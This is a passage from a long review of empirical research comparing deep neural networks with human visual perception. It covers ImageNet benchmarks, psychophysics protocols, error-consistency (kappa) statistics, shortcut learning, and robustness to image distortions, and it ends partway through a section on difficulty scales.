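# Where deep neural networks and humans diverge in perception: the empirical evidence

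## What is compared when networks are compared with people

A deep neural network is a many-layered computer model that gets its connection strengths from training on data, not from rules written by a programmer. Image-recognition networks now name the objects in photographs about as accurately as people do, and more accurately on some standard tests. For over a decade, vision scientists and machine-learning researchers have asked whether these networks also reach their answers in a similar way to people. Much of the evidence suggests that they do not, since networks and people fail on different images, depend on different features and disagree about which objects are alike. Here, "misalignment" means this kind of mismatch in perceptual behaviour, not anything about a system's goals.

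The comparison took its present form after 2012, when a network named AlexNet won the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. A program makes an error in this contest when the right label is not among its five best guesses. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) reports that AlexNet trained on 1.2 million images and then classified 50,000 new ones with an error rate of 16.4%, against 25.8% for the previous year's best program, which was not a deep network. The network in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reached 4.94%, just under a published human figure of 5.1%. That figure came from one well-practised person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives results for two trained annotators, and the other had an error rate of about 12%, roughly double that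 of a leading network on the same images. The 2015 paper warned that its result did not make machine vision better than human vision in general.

### How an image classifier works

A network consists of simple units that each multiply their inputs by a set of weights, add up the products and pass the total through a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. Kriegeskorte and Golan (2019), in *Neural network models and deep learning*, interpret the weighted sum as a comparison between the incoming pattern and a reference pattern defined by the weights, with a closer match producing a stronger response. The first layer of units receives pixel values, each later layer receives the outputs of the one before, and the last layer has one output per class. AlexNet, small by present standards, has more than 650,000 units and 60 million adjustable values.

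The weights start out random. A training program feeds the network a small batch of labelled images and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels. Backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a slight change in each weight would change the loss. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch. The quantity that training improves is called the training objective. The classic objective is to match the correct labels, but some objectives need no labels, and others measure how well a network pairs photographs with their captions.

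The network outputs a list of 1,000 numbers, one for each class. A final step, the softmax, usually converts them into positive values that sum to one, and the class with the highest value counts as the network's answer. This procedure does not depend on how a person would reach the label or which mistakes a person would make.

A network's architecture, the way its units are connected, belongs to one of two main families. One is the convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image. Each unit in an early layer therefore depends on a small patch of pixels, called its receptive field. Receptive fields widen from layer to layer because each layer combines neighbouring outputs from the one below. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) uses the term locality for the assumption behind this design, that neighbouring pixels are more related than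 distant ones. Because the filters are the same at every position, when an object moves across the image, the responses move with it and otherwise stay much the same.

A vision transformer has far less of this built in. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut each image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels on a side, which gives 196 patches for a 224 by 224 pixel image. The network converts each patch into a list of numbers, adds a code for its position, and processes the patches through layers in which every patch exchanges information with every other. The classifier predicts the label from an extra list of numbers processed alongside the patches. When training begins, the position codes contain no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn the spatial layout of images from many examples. Trained on ImageNet's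 1.3 million labelled photographs without special precautions against overfitting, these transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million to 300 million training images, they matched or exceeded the convolutional networks.

In both families, every layer represents an image as a list of numbers. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (Cadieu, Hong and colleagues, 2014) compared AlexNet with recordings from monkeys, using the 4,096 numbers from the layer just before the output. These numbers make each photograph a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, where photographs that the network treats as similar lie close together. A single coordinate means little, because a unit in one network need not correspond to any one unit in another network or to any one neuron. Researchers therefore often compare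 the relations between images, testing whether those that lie close together for the network also look alike to people or evoke similar brain activity. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree.

### How researchers obtain human answers

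The human data are mostly responses, collected with methods from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how responses depend on carefully controlled stimuli. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) set out a protocol that many later comparisons follow. An image appears on a screen for 200 milliseconds, about as long as the eye rests on one spot, and a noise pattern immediately replaces it for another 200 milliseconds. The observer then clicks one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair or airplane. This is a forced choice, meaning the observer has to pick a category even when unsure, so blind guessing is right one time in 16 (6.25%).

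The short exposure and the noise pattern are used to limit how much feedback within the brain can contribute, because standard networks pass information in one direction only. The 16 categories are used because ImageNet has separate classes for over a hundred breeds of dog, whereas people who see a German shepherd naturally call it a dog. To get a comparable answer from a network, Geirhos and colleagues summed the softmax values of all the ImageNet classes in each everyday category and took the category with the largest sum.

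One click from one person is weak evidence, since attention lapses and guesses are sometimes right. For *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues collected 85,120 trials from 90 observers in a darkened room, with a calibrated screen and a fixed viewing distance. They showed the same images to several people. In the 2018 experiments, different observers had seen different images, which allowed comparisons of average accuracy but not of whether people and networks fail on the same images.

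Repeated answers also show how much people disagree, which limits how well any model can match them. Suppose ten people name the object in each of 100 blurred photographs. All ten agree on 50 of the photographs, and they split six to four on the other 50. A model's score is the share of these individual answers that it matches. The best possible model always gives the majority answer, so it matches every answer where people agree and 60% of answers where they split, or 80% overall. This 80% is the noise ceiling, the highest score that human disagreement allows. A model that scores 72% has reached nine tenths of the ceiling, and measuring it against 100% would make it look much less human than it is.

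Many studies use a simpler reference, which is how often each person agrees with the other people in the experiment. In the example, this human-to-human agreement is about 73%, below the ceiling because any one person is sometimes in the minority. A model can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with one another.

### Three senses of divergence

A network can differ from people in its accuracy, in the errors it makes, or in the internal organisation behind its answers. Accuracy is the easiest to measure, by showing both the same images and counting the correct answers. Networks can be more or less accurate than people. A network that recognises images people cannot may be more useful as a result, but it is a worse model of human vision.

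A person and a network can be equally accurate but make different errors. They agree on an image when both get it right or both get it wrong. If each gets 90 of 100 images right, they agree on all 100 if they fail on the same ten, and on only 80 if their errors do not overlap. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 82, so a raw agreement of 82% shows no similarity beyond their equal accuracy. Error consistency is a measure that corrects for this chance agreement.

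A network and a person can give identical answers but reach them differently. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with an anecdote about laboratory rats that learned a maze, apparently by telling apart subtle shades of colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour. The paper describes a "same strategy assumption" in work on networks, the tacit belief that human-like performance implies a human-like method. Some internal differences are trivial, since units are not neurons. The interesting question is whether a network uses the same features as people and groups images in the same way. Further tests on ordinary photographs cannot settle this. Researchers need images on which the possible strategies give different answers,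 or a way to compare representations directly, such as an odd-one-out task, in which people pick the least similar of three items.

### Why a close match seemed likely

The early evidence for a match came largely from macaque monkeys, particularly their inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last in a chain of brain areas that support object recognition. For *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues recorded from 168 sites in IT while two monkeys viewed 5,760 images of objects on unrelated backgrounds. They then measured how well each of thousands of small convolutional networks categorised the objects in the same images, and how well a weighted sum of its outputs predicted the activity at each recording site for images not used to set the weights.

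The two abilities were correlated, at 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among designs that the researchers had optimised for categorisation. A larger network, which matched people on the object recognition task, predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT responses, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Like the noise ceiling, this score allows for variation that no model could predict, because a neuron's response to the same image varies from trial to trial. The researchers fitted only the final weighting to brain data. Category knowledge alone did not account for the result, since a hypothetical model with perfect access to the labels predicted IT responses less well.

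Cadieu and colleagues reached a compatible result in the same year with 1,960 images. After they matched the networks to the recordings in noise and number of measurements, the best networks separated object categories as well as IT did. Cadieu and colleagues left open whether the underlying computations were alike. Still, the two papers together suggested an attractive research programme, in which building networks that recognise objects ever better would also produce good models of primate vision.

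Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, show that networks got better at predicting responses in the inferior temporal cortex until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, and that predictions have worsened as accuracy has risen further. In a 2023 review of behavioural experiments, Wichmann and Geirhos judged networks to be promising but not yet adequate models of how people recognise objects at a glance.

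### Shortcuts and the candidate sources

One explanation is that networks succeed by using shortcuts, which are features that predict the labels in the training data but are not what people use. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned location, whereas a person would have used shape. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so distinguishing them required testing the network on out-of-distribution images, meaning images of a kind that was absent or rare in training.

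Shortcuts seem to matter well beyond such toy cases. *What Do Visual Neural Networks Learn?* (2025) reviews experiments designed to isolate the cues that networks use. It concludes that networks have learned relatively low-level cues, which work extremely well on internet images but poorly on many other images that people classify effortlessly.

Identifying a shortcut shows what a network has learned but doesn't explain why. The star-and-moon case helps illustrate the main possible explanations. The training data contributed, since location would have been useless if the shapes had appeared anywhere. Architecture mattered too. The network had no convolutional filters, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken this particular shortcut. The usual training objective for classification also contributes, because it encourages a network to stop learning once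 it has found one simple predictor that works. A larger network and more pictures with the same arrangement would not have helped, though a larger and more varied training set might have. Finally, the test itself can create an apparent difference between people and networks, or conceal a real one, through exposure time, the choice of images and the conversion of 1,000 outputs into 16 answers.

People differ from networks in most of these respects at once. *Comparing the Visual Representations and Performance of Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, a review in psychology, conjectures that two differences matter most, one in training data and the other mainly in architecture. Training images lack much of what human experience contains, including important cues to depth, information from the other senses and any connection to the observer's own actions and goals. Human attention and working memory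 are limited, which favours compressed representations that keep what a task requires, and networks typically lack adaptations to such limits.

Geirhos and colleagues chose the 52 networks in their 2021 study to differ in objective, architecture and amount of training data. But these properties tend to change together, which makes it hard to tell which one explains a difference between networks. Vision transformers became competitive only with very large training sets, so a comparison between a transformer trained on 300 million images and a convolutional network trained on ImageNet changes both the architecture and the data. If the transformer's errors are more like those of humans, either could be the reason.

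## When a difference in scores is a difference in seeing

A network may score lower than people on a set of images because it sees them differently. It may also score lower because the test kept it from giving answers it was capable of, or gave people an advantage. The scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, approaches this problem with a distinction between competence and performance, taken from linguistics and developmental psychology. Competence is what a system knows, meaning the internal rules and states that explain an ability, and performance is what the system does when tested. For example, babies' poor motor control hides what they know about gravity. They drop their toys as if they knew nothing about it, but when psychologists show them some objects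 resting on a surface and others floating in mid-air, they stare longer at the floating ones, as if they had expected those to fall.

Removing such a constraint can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but perhaps only because their vocal tracts cannot produce the sounds. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. That made it much more likely that chimpanzees really lack linguistic ability.

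People and networks also work under different constraints. Human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, while a network can receive the whole image at one resolution. A network trained on ImageNet must answer with one of its 1,000 labels, while a person can say that something looks like a crossword puzzle but isn't one. Firestone describes three ways to make the comparison fairer:

- Limit the machine, for example by passing its images through a model of the human retina. When researchers did this and then computed image changes that made networks mistake a cat for a dog, the changes looked doglike to people too.
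- Limit the human, with brief exposures or a fixed set of labels. Under the second restriction, people can guess a network's labels for some apparently meaningless images more often than chance.
- Align the task, which can mean giving each side different materials. Studies of reward use water for rats and money for human adults, because identical rewards would not be equivalent.

Researchers could excuse any failure by appealing to hidden competence, so the argument has force only when someone names a constraint, removes it and finds that the gap shrinks. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns of the opposite danger, that critics often score machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do.

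### Two gaps that changed under new tests

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) applied this approach in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*. Their five points are to isolate the property under study, align the conditions, separate necessary mechanisms from merely sufficient ones, test whether a finding generalises, and avoid reading human strategies into machines. They re-examined two published differences and added a comparison of their own.

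One published difference concerns how much of an object an observer needs to see. In 2016, Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. Between the smallest recognisable fragment and a slightly reduced version, the share of people who recognised the object fell by an average of 71 percentage points. For computer vision algorithms shown the same fragments, the drop was 14 points. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the algorithms lack.

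However, the experimenters had chosen those fragments because people could only just recognise them. Funke and colleagues repeated the search with a network, keeping the most recognisable crop at each step until the network gave the correct class a probability below one half. On fragments chosen this way, the network's drop averaged 0.99. The sudden collapse was therefore not unique to people, although people and the network still differed in which fragments they could recognise.

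The figure of 0.99 should be treated with some caution. The network recognised only three of the nine usable photographs even when shown the whole image, although a larger set of ImageNet photographs also produced a large drop. The human and network figures also measure different things, because the first compares shares of a group of people and the second compares probabilities from a single network, which tend to lie near zero or one. The experiment shows that networks can have a sharp drop, but not that their drop is sharper than that of humans.

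The other published difference was in judging whether two shapes are the same. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018) reports that convolutional networks did consistently worse on these problems than on problems about spatial arrangement. Firestone thought this difference survives a fair test. People and networks choose between the same two answers, the images do not seem tailored to people, and even ducklings can do similar tasks. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million.

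Funke and colleagues objected that the people had a lifetime of visual experience before they saw those six examples. They took a 50-layer convolutional network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs and trained it further on 28,000 images per problem. It scored above 90% on all 23 problems in the test, including the same-different ones. The network had no feedback connections, so this result undermined the claim that same-different judgments require them. With only 1,000 images per problem, the same-different problems were again harder than the spatial ones.

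A high score on new images of the kind a network was trained on still does not show that it has learned sameness in general. *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (2020) notes that the same type of network did poorly on a more tightly controlled version of the task. In *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023), models reached about 99% on one same-different problem, but none was highly accurate across all 14 test sets.

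Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) had more success in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*. They took a vision transformer trained with CLIP, a method that teaches networks to match photographs with captions, and trained it further on pairs of random squiggles. It then averaged 97.8% on three other kinds of objects, including photographs of real things. Networks that started from random weights stayed at chance even on new squiggles. The images used for further training also mattered. After further training on photographs of objects instead, the same transformer scored at chance (50%) on squiggles. One of the five training runs on squiggles also generalised much less well. So the difference that Firestone judged to be deep depends heavily on what a network has learned beforehand.

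### Where test conditions differ

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much viewing conditions affect people's scores on 960 questions about images from ten existing benchmarks. Online participants who read the question before seeing the image got 68.7% right when the image appeared for 80 milliseconds, and 81.0% when they could look for as long as they liked. When the question came after the image, the scores were 66.9% and 75.8%. Twenty models answered the same questions. Fourteen were vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words, and the other six pick the answer whose text best matches the image. Thirteen of the 20 scored higher than people who saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, but only six scored higher than people who read the question first and had unlimited viewing time.

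The right viewing time depends on the claim. Wichmann and Geirhos defend brief exposures and quick responses for studies of recognition at a glance, because they want answers that come from perception rather than reasoning. Brief exposures would be a poor basis for claims about everything people can see. Humans' advantage in recognizing objects in unusual poses also depends on viewing time. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) compares models with established findings on how people search a display, and lists limiting human viewing time as a control that still needs to be run. Without time to search, people might behave more like the models.

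Most published human scores cannot be checked this way. Of the 101 benchmark papers Kang and colleagues reviewed, 52 had no human score and only one gave a time limit. Screen size can also matter. On a benchmark that requires finding small details in large images, the published human score was 98.95%, but participants in the new study reached only 60.6% in their best condition. Kang and colleagues suggest that some details may have been too small to make out.

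Giving people two answer options and a model four could produce a large gap in scores even if both knew exactly the same answers. Most of the questions in *HumanVQA* had two options. For 192 of them, *HumanVQA* also tested people with the original set of two to five, which lowered their accuracy by 16 to 21 points. Much of this drop probably comes from fewer lucky guesses. If people knew 47% of the answers and guessed the rest, they would score about 74% with two options, and about 60% if each guess had a one in four chance of being right. The measured scores in the easiest condition were 73.6% and 57.8%.

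Firestone imagines two people looking at Michelangelo's *David*. One says "man" and the other says "marble". They may see the statue the same way but disagree about what they should name. People can ask for clarification, whereas an image classifier gets no instructions beyond the labels in its training data. Vision-language models do accept instructions, but an instruction does not reproduce a physical limit on viewing. Kang and colleagues asked 12 models to predict what a person would answer under each viewing condition, such as after an 80-millisecond glimpse. The models' accuracy varied by at most 3 points across the conditions, while people's varied by 14.

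A lifetime of visual experience helps people solve same-different problems, but models may have an advantage on famous test images that appeared in their training data. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested models on classic visual illusions and on altered versions of them. Many gave the same response after the visual evidence had changed, so a high score on the originals may reflect memory. New or altered images are a better test for both people and models.

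**Readout.** Turning a network's internal numbers into an answer takes a further step, and the choice of step can change the score. In *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models*, Frontera Del Valle (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to locate objects in 200 photographs by choosing one of nine positions. It was right 68.5% of the time when the options were in English and 20.0% when the same positions were given as pixel coordinates. Chance was 11.1%. Two models that were practically tied with English options finished 39 points apart with pixel coordinates, and 54 points apart with a different coordinate system, this time with the other model ahead. GPT-4o did not show the drop from English to pixel coordinates.

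Researchers can also bypass the model's answer by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input. In *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), a model matched squiggles correctly 41% of the time, while a probe reached 64%. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used altered images in which the correct count differed from the familiar one. Among cases where the model wrongly gave the familiar count, a probe had favoured the correct count at an earlier layer in about half for a smaller model and 62.5% for a larger one. However, a probe learns from its own labelled examples, so its success shows that the information is present but doesn't show that the model can use it.

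Even a yes-or-no classifier has a readout, the cut-off between its two answers. When Funke and colleagues tested a network on new kinds of images, they chose the best cut-off for each kind so that a badly placed cut-off would not be mistaken for a failure to tell the images apart.

### Equal scores, different strategies

The opposite mistake is to treat equal scores as evidence that a person and a network see the same way. On a test with 60 ordinary photographs, 20 black silhouettes and 20 photographs of objects behind a fence, a person might get everything right except the objects behind the fence, and a network everything except the silhouettes. Both would score 80% without ever failing on the same image, and they would tie only because the test has as many silhouettes as fence photographs. Without the silhouettes, the network would score 100% and the person 75%. Without the fence photographs,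 the scores would be reversed.

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), exposes the difference by correcting for chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement here is 0.60. Two observers who were each right 80% of the time and made errors independently would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the images. So κ = (0.60 − 0.68) / 0.32 = −0.25, which means the observed errors overlap less than they would by chance. If both observers had failed on the same 20 images, κ would be 1.

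*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) explains that kappa is easiest to interpret when accuracies are similar. If a person gets 95% of images right and a network 60%, kappa cannot exceed about 0.15, even if the network fails on every image the person fails on. The paper recommends choosing images that people get right about half the time. Measures of representational similarity raise the related problem of model recovery, which is whether a measure can identify the model that produced the data.

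In the third comparison in Funke and colleagues' paper, the task was to detect whether an image contained a closed outline among scattered line segments. People were right 88.4% of the time and a network 99.95%. But when the researchers changed the thickness or colour of the lines, the network's accuracy fell to near chance on several versions. Its high score is therefore not good evidence that it followed the line around to see whether it closed, as people do. People scored 90.5% with white lines instead of black, but the researchers largely assumed, and did not report testing, that people would cope with the other changes.

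A second network, which could use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels, still reached almost 90%. It had apparently learned that a short line with a loose end meant an open outline, because the surrounding segments were all longer. The first network succeeded on some images where this clue failed, so it probably relied on something else, which the experiment did not identify.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

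- The images, and the way researchers chose them. Images selected because one side finds them difficult can create a gap.
- The visible detail and the time available, with a viewing time that suits the claim.
- The question, the answer options and the scoring rule, including the score that guessing would produce.
- Relevant experience before the test, or at least images that are new to both sides.
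- The readout. If there are several reasonable ways to turn a network's outputs into answers, the gap should survive a change from one to another.
- Overall accuracy, as nearly as possible, when the claim is about whether people and networks make the same errors.

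## Recognition of distorted and unusual images

When people and networks both name nearly every photograph correctly, there are too few errors to compare. Researchers therefore degrade the photographs, for example with noise or blur, until both begin to make mistakes, then check which fails first and whether they fail on the same images.

### Twelve distortions

In their 2018 experiments, Geirhos and colleagues tested people and three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet (GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) on images distorted in twelve ways. Participants saw each image briefly and chose one of 16 categories. Two distortions changed only the colours. Others lowered the contrast, added random noise to every pixel, blurred the image, kept only its fine detail (high-pass filtering) or rotated it by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Phase noise shifted the wave patterns that make up an image against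 one another, breaking up its edges. Power equalisation gave every image the same balance of coarse and fine detail, and three "eidolon" distortions smeared and displaced parts of the picture. Most distortions came in seven or eight strengths. Five or six people took part in nearly every experiment, for a total of 82,880 trials.

Accuracy fell for both people and networks as the distortions grew stronger, but usually faster for the networks. People and networks did about equally well with the colour changes. People had a small advantage with low contrast, phase noise and power equalisation, and a larger one with added noise, blur, high-pass filtering, rotation and the eidolon distortions.

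As the images became more distorted, people continued to spread their answers roughly evenly over the 16 categories, while each network increasingly concentrated its answers in a few. ResNet-152 classified almost every image as a bottle under strong noise, and as a dog or a bird under phase noise. The number of training images in each category did not fully explain these biases.

Geirhos and colleagues trained 50-layer networks from scratch on images with most of the distortions, one distortion per network. Each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on, so neither the architecture nor the training method prevented networks from recognizing noisy or blurred images. But training on one distortion did not generally help with others, and sometimes reduced accuracy on them.

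The clearest case involved uniform noise, which changes the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. A network trained on either kind was close to chance on the other. Networks trained on every distortion in this experiment except one of these two still got only 11 to 14% right on the omitted kind. Chance was about 6%, and a network trained on the omitted kind exceeded 70%.

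Geirhos and colleagues claimed that people would find the two kinds of noise about equally hard, but they based this on informal comparisons and did not formally test people on salt-and-pepper noise. The wider contrast between people and networks does not depend on that claim, because the participants had never practised on most of the distortions and still recognised the objects better than ImageNet-trained networks did. They may have had more general practice, however, from a lifetime of seeing in rain, snow and poor light.

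### How error consistency works

To compare errors image by image, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between two raters. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that is possible, which is 1 − expected agreement. For observers who are right on shares p₁ and p₂ of the images, the expected agreement is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong:

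expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Two observers with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 would be expected to agree by chance on 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62 of the images. If they actually agree on 74%, κ = (0.74 − 0.62) / 0.38, or about 0.32.

Klein and colleagues proved that when two observers are equally accurate, kappa can be read as if one copied the other's result, right or wrong, on a fraction c of the images and was right or wrong independently on the rest. The two would always agree on the copied images and agree at the chance rate elsewhere, so their observed agreement would be c + (1 − c) × expected agreement. Putting this into the formula for kappa gives κ = c. A kappa of 0.32 therefore corresponds to the agreement that would result if one observer had copied the other on 32% of the images.

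Kappa depends only on whether each answer is right, so if a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a network calls it a truck, they count as agreeing. A high kappa does not prove that two observers use the same method, because different methods can fail on the same images. A kappa near zero is more informative, because observers with the same method should find the same images hard unless they are mostly guessing.

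### Networks share errors with one another

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to 16 convolutional networks and ten people, using silhouettes, line drawings and cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. On the cue-conflict images, kappa was 0.331 between one person and another and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. Networks agreed with one another more than people did on all three kinds of image. The two networks that agreed most had a kappa of 0.793, although one had 18 layers and the other 121, and their layers were connected quite differently.

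Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet did not make more human-like errors on the cue-conflict images or the line drawings. On the cue-conflict images, AlexNet had a kappa of 0.080 with people, slightly above the much more accurate ResNet-50. More accurate networks did make more human-like errors on silhouettes. On ordinary ImageNet photographs they made errors that were less human-like, but only two people had classified those photographs.

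The 2020 comparison also tested a popular explanation for the mismatch, that standard networks lack the brain's feedback connections. CORnet-S, which has such recurrent connections and is modelled on the primate visual system, led a benchmark of similarity to the brain at the time. Its kappa with people was 0.066, almost the same as ResNet-50's, and its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.711. Adding recurrence alone is therefore not enough to make a network's errors human-like.

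### What larger training sets changed

The 2021 model-vs-human benchmark by Geirhos and colleagues has 17 sets of images. Twelve repeat the distortions from 2018. The other five contain sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and photographs redone in the style of paintings. The 52 networks tested were trained on from about one million to nearly one billion images.

The gap in accuracy between networks and people largely closed. ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet alone, averaged 55.9% across the 17 sets. A vision transformer trained on 14 million images averaged 73.3%, above the human average. Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million images labeled by another network, reached 82.9%, well above the human average. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, so they might have done better with more time.

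Errors changed much less. A vision transformer trained with CLIP on 400 million captioned images had the highest average kappa with people, at 0.281. ResNet-50 scored 0.208. Noisy Student was nearly twice as accurate as AlexNet, but their scores were about the same, at 0.169 and 0.165. People agreed with one another more than with any network.

The averages combine two patterns. On sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs, people were still more accurate than most networks, and networks that came closer to human accuracy also made more human-like errors. On sketches, the best networks approached the human level of agreement. On the other 12 sets, where leading networks were more accurate than people, more accurate networks did not have higher kappa.

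More training data was the factor most clearly associated with higher scores on both measures, but comparing CLIP with Noisy Student shows that quantity is not enough. To find what made CLIP different, Geirhos and colleagues used it to relabel ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, which brought little improvement. A version of CLIP that used a ResNet-50 instead of a transformer did poorly on most distortions, so the caption-matching objective was not sufficient either. CLIP's advantage seems to depend on a combination of architecture and objective.

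The researchers suggested that such different networks fail on the same images because networks trained on the same photographs learn the same shortcuts. If so, changing a network's training data should alter its errors more than changing its architecture. When ResNet-50 and VGG-16 were both trained on ImageNet, the kappa between them was 0.56 on painting-style images and 0.68 on line drawings. Between two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a painting-style version of it, kappa was only 0.09 and 0.10 on the same two image types. The difference was much smaller for silhouettes, where kappa was 0.71 between the two architectures and 0.67 between the two copies of ResNet-50.

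### How far to trust a kappa score

Early studies reported kappa without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimated one by bootstrapping. They randomly resampled the original trials thousands of times, with repeats allowed, recalculated kappa each time, and used the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. In simulations with 400 trials, this interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between human–human and human–network kappa in the 2021 benchmark. Individual conditions in that benchmark contained only 160 to 640 images.

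Klein and colleagues applied the method to the whole benchmark and reached the same main conclusion, that people agree with one another more than networks agree with them. The ranking of networks was less certain because every network's interval overlapped those of its immediate neighbours, although most pairs kept the same order across resamplings. On Brain-Score, a widely used benchmark that includes the same human data, a version of CLIP came first, but any of the other leading networks could have been second. A difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between two networks is therefore poor evidence that one is more human-like.

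More trials would not remove the second weakness, which is that unequal accuracies limit kappa. Two observers with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 must differ on at least 10% of the images, so their agreement cannot exceed 0.90 and their kappa cannot exceed 0.28 / 0.38, or about 0.74. If one observer makes no errors and the other makes some, kappa is zero.

People tend to have similar accuracies, which allows a high kappa, whereas a network may be far more or less accurate than a person on the same images. Unequal accuracy may therefore explain some of the difference between human–human and human–network kappa. The same effect may have contributed to the 2021 pattern in which networks that approached human accuracy also gained in kappa.

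Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer. If people get half the images right, kappa equals the fraction of copied responses even when the network's accuracy differs. For practical experiments, they suggest an accuracy of around 75%, and never above 90%, which also keeps human participants motivated.

### Distortions that the web does not contain

High accuracy on distorted images is evidence of robustness only if the distortions are new to the network. Blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures are common online, so a network trained on hundreds of millions of web images has probably seen many of them. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) searched LAION, a very large collection of web images with captions, and easily found pictures with distortions like those in an older benchmark. It then introduced six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur online.

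Nineteen people classified the distorted photographs into 16 categories, in 11,400 trials. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, far longer than in the earlier experiments. The table compares their accuracy, averaged over five strengths of each distortion, with the best result among the models listed in the paper.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: small photographs of matching colour replace parts of the image | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
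| Vertical lines: short, bent line segments replace the image | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Glitched: horizontal shifts displace regions and colours | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard: brightness changes from square to square | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes: circles, squares and stars cover the image | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers: small patches of other photographs cover the image | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

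Across all six, the average person scored 47.0% and the best model, a large vision transformer called EVA, scored 67.5%. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, scored 54.1%, and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. People therefore no longer outperformed the best models, as they had in 2018, even on distortions chosen to be unfamiliar.

The models outperformed humans most on the luminance checkerboard and the two distortions that cover the object. At the highest strength, the stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models used the remaining background, which could let a model name the right category without recognising much of the object. For most distortions, even the hardest images contain usable information. After further training on the same distortions, one transformer's accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6%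 on vertical lines.

Li and colleagues give the range of kappa between models and people as roughly 0.15 to 0.45 in one place and 0 to 0.4 in another. They conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. That conclusion needs some caution because only one person saw each image, so there is no human–human kappa for comparison, and because unequal accuracy limits the scores. On geometric shapes, the average person scored 34.3% and the best model 81.0%, so kappa over those images could not exceed about 0.22, even if the model got every image right that the person did.

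### Ordering distortions by human difficulty

The strength settings of different distortions have no common scale, because a level of blur cannot be compared directly with a level of contrast. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the 2021 human data with a scale based on how hard people found the images. They converted each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, and calculated a score for each of 65 combinations of distortion and strength:

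score = (mean logit for distorted images − mean logit for undistorted images) / standard deviation of the logits for undistorted images

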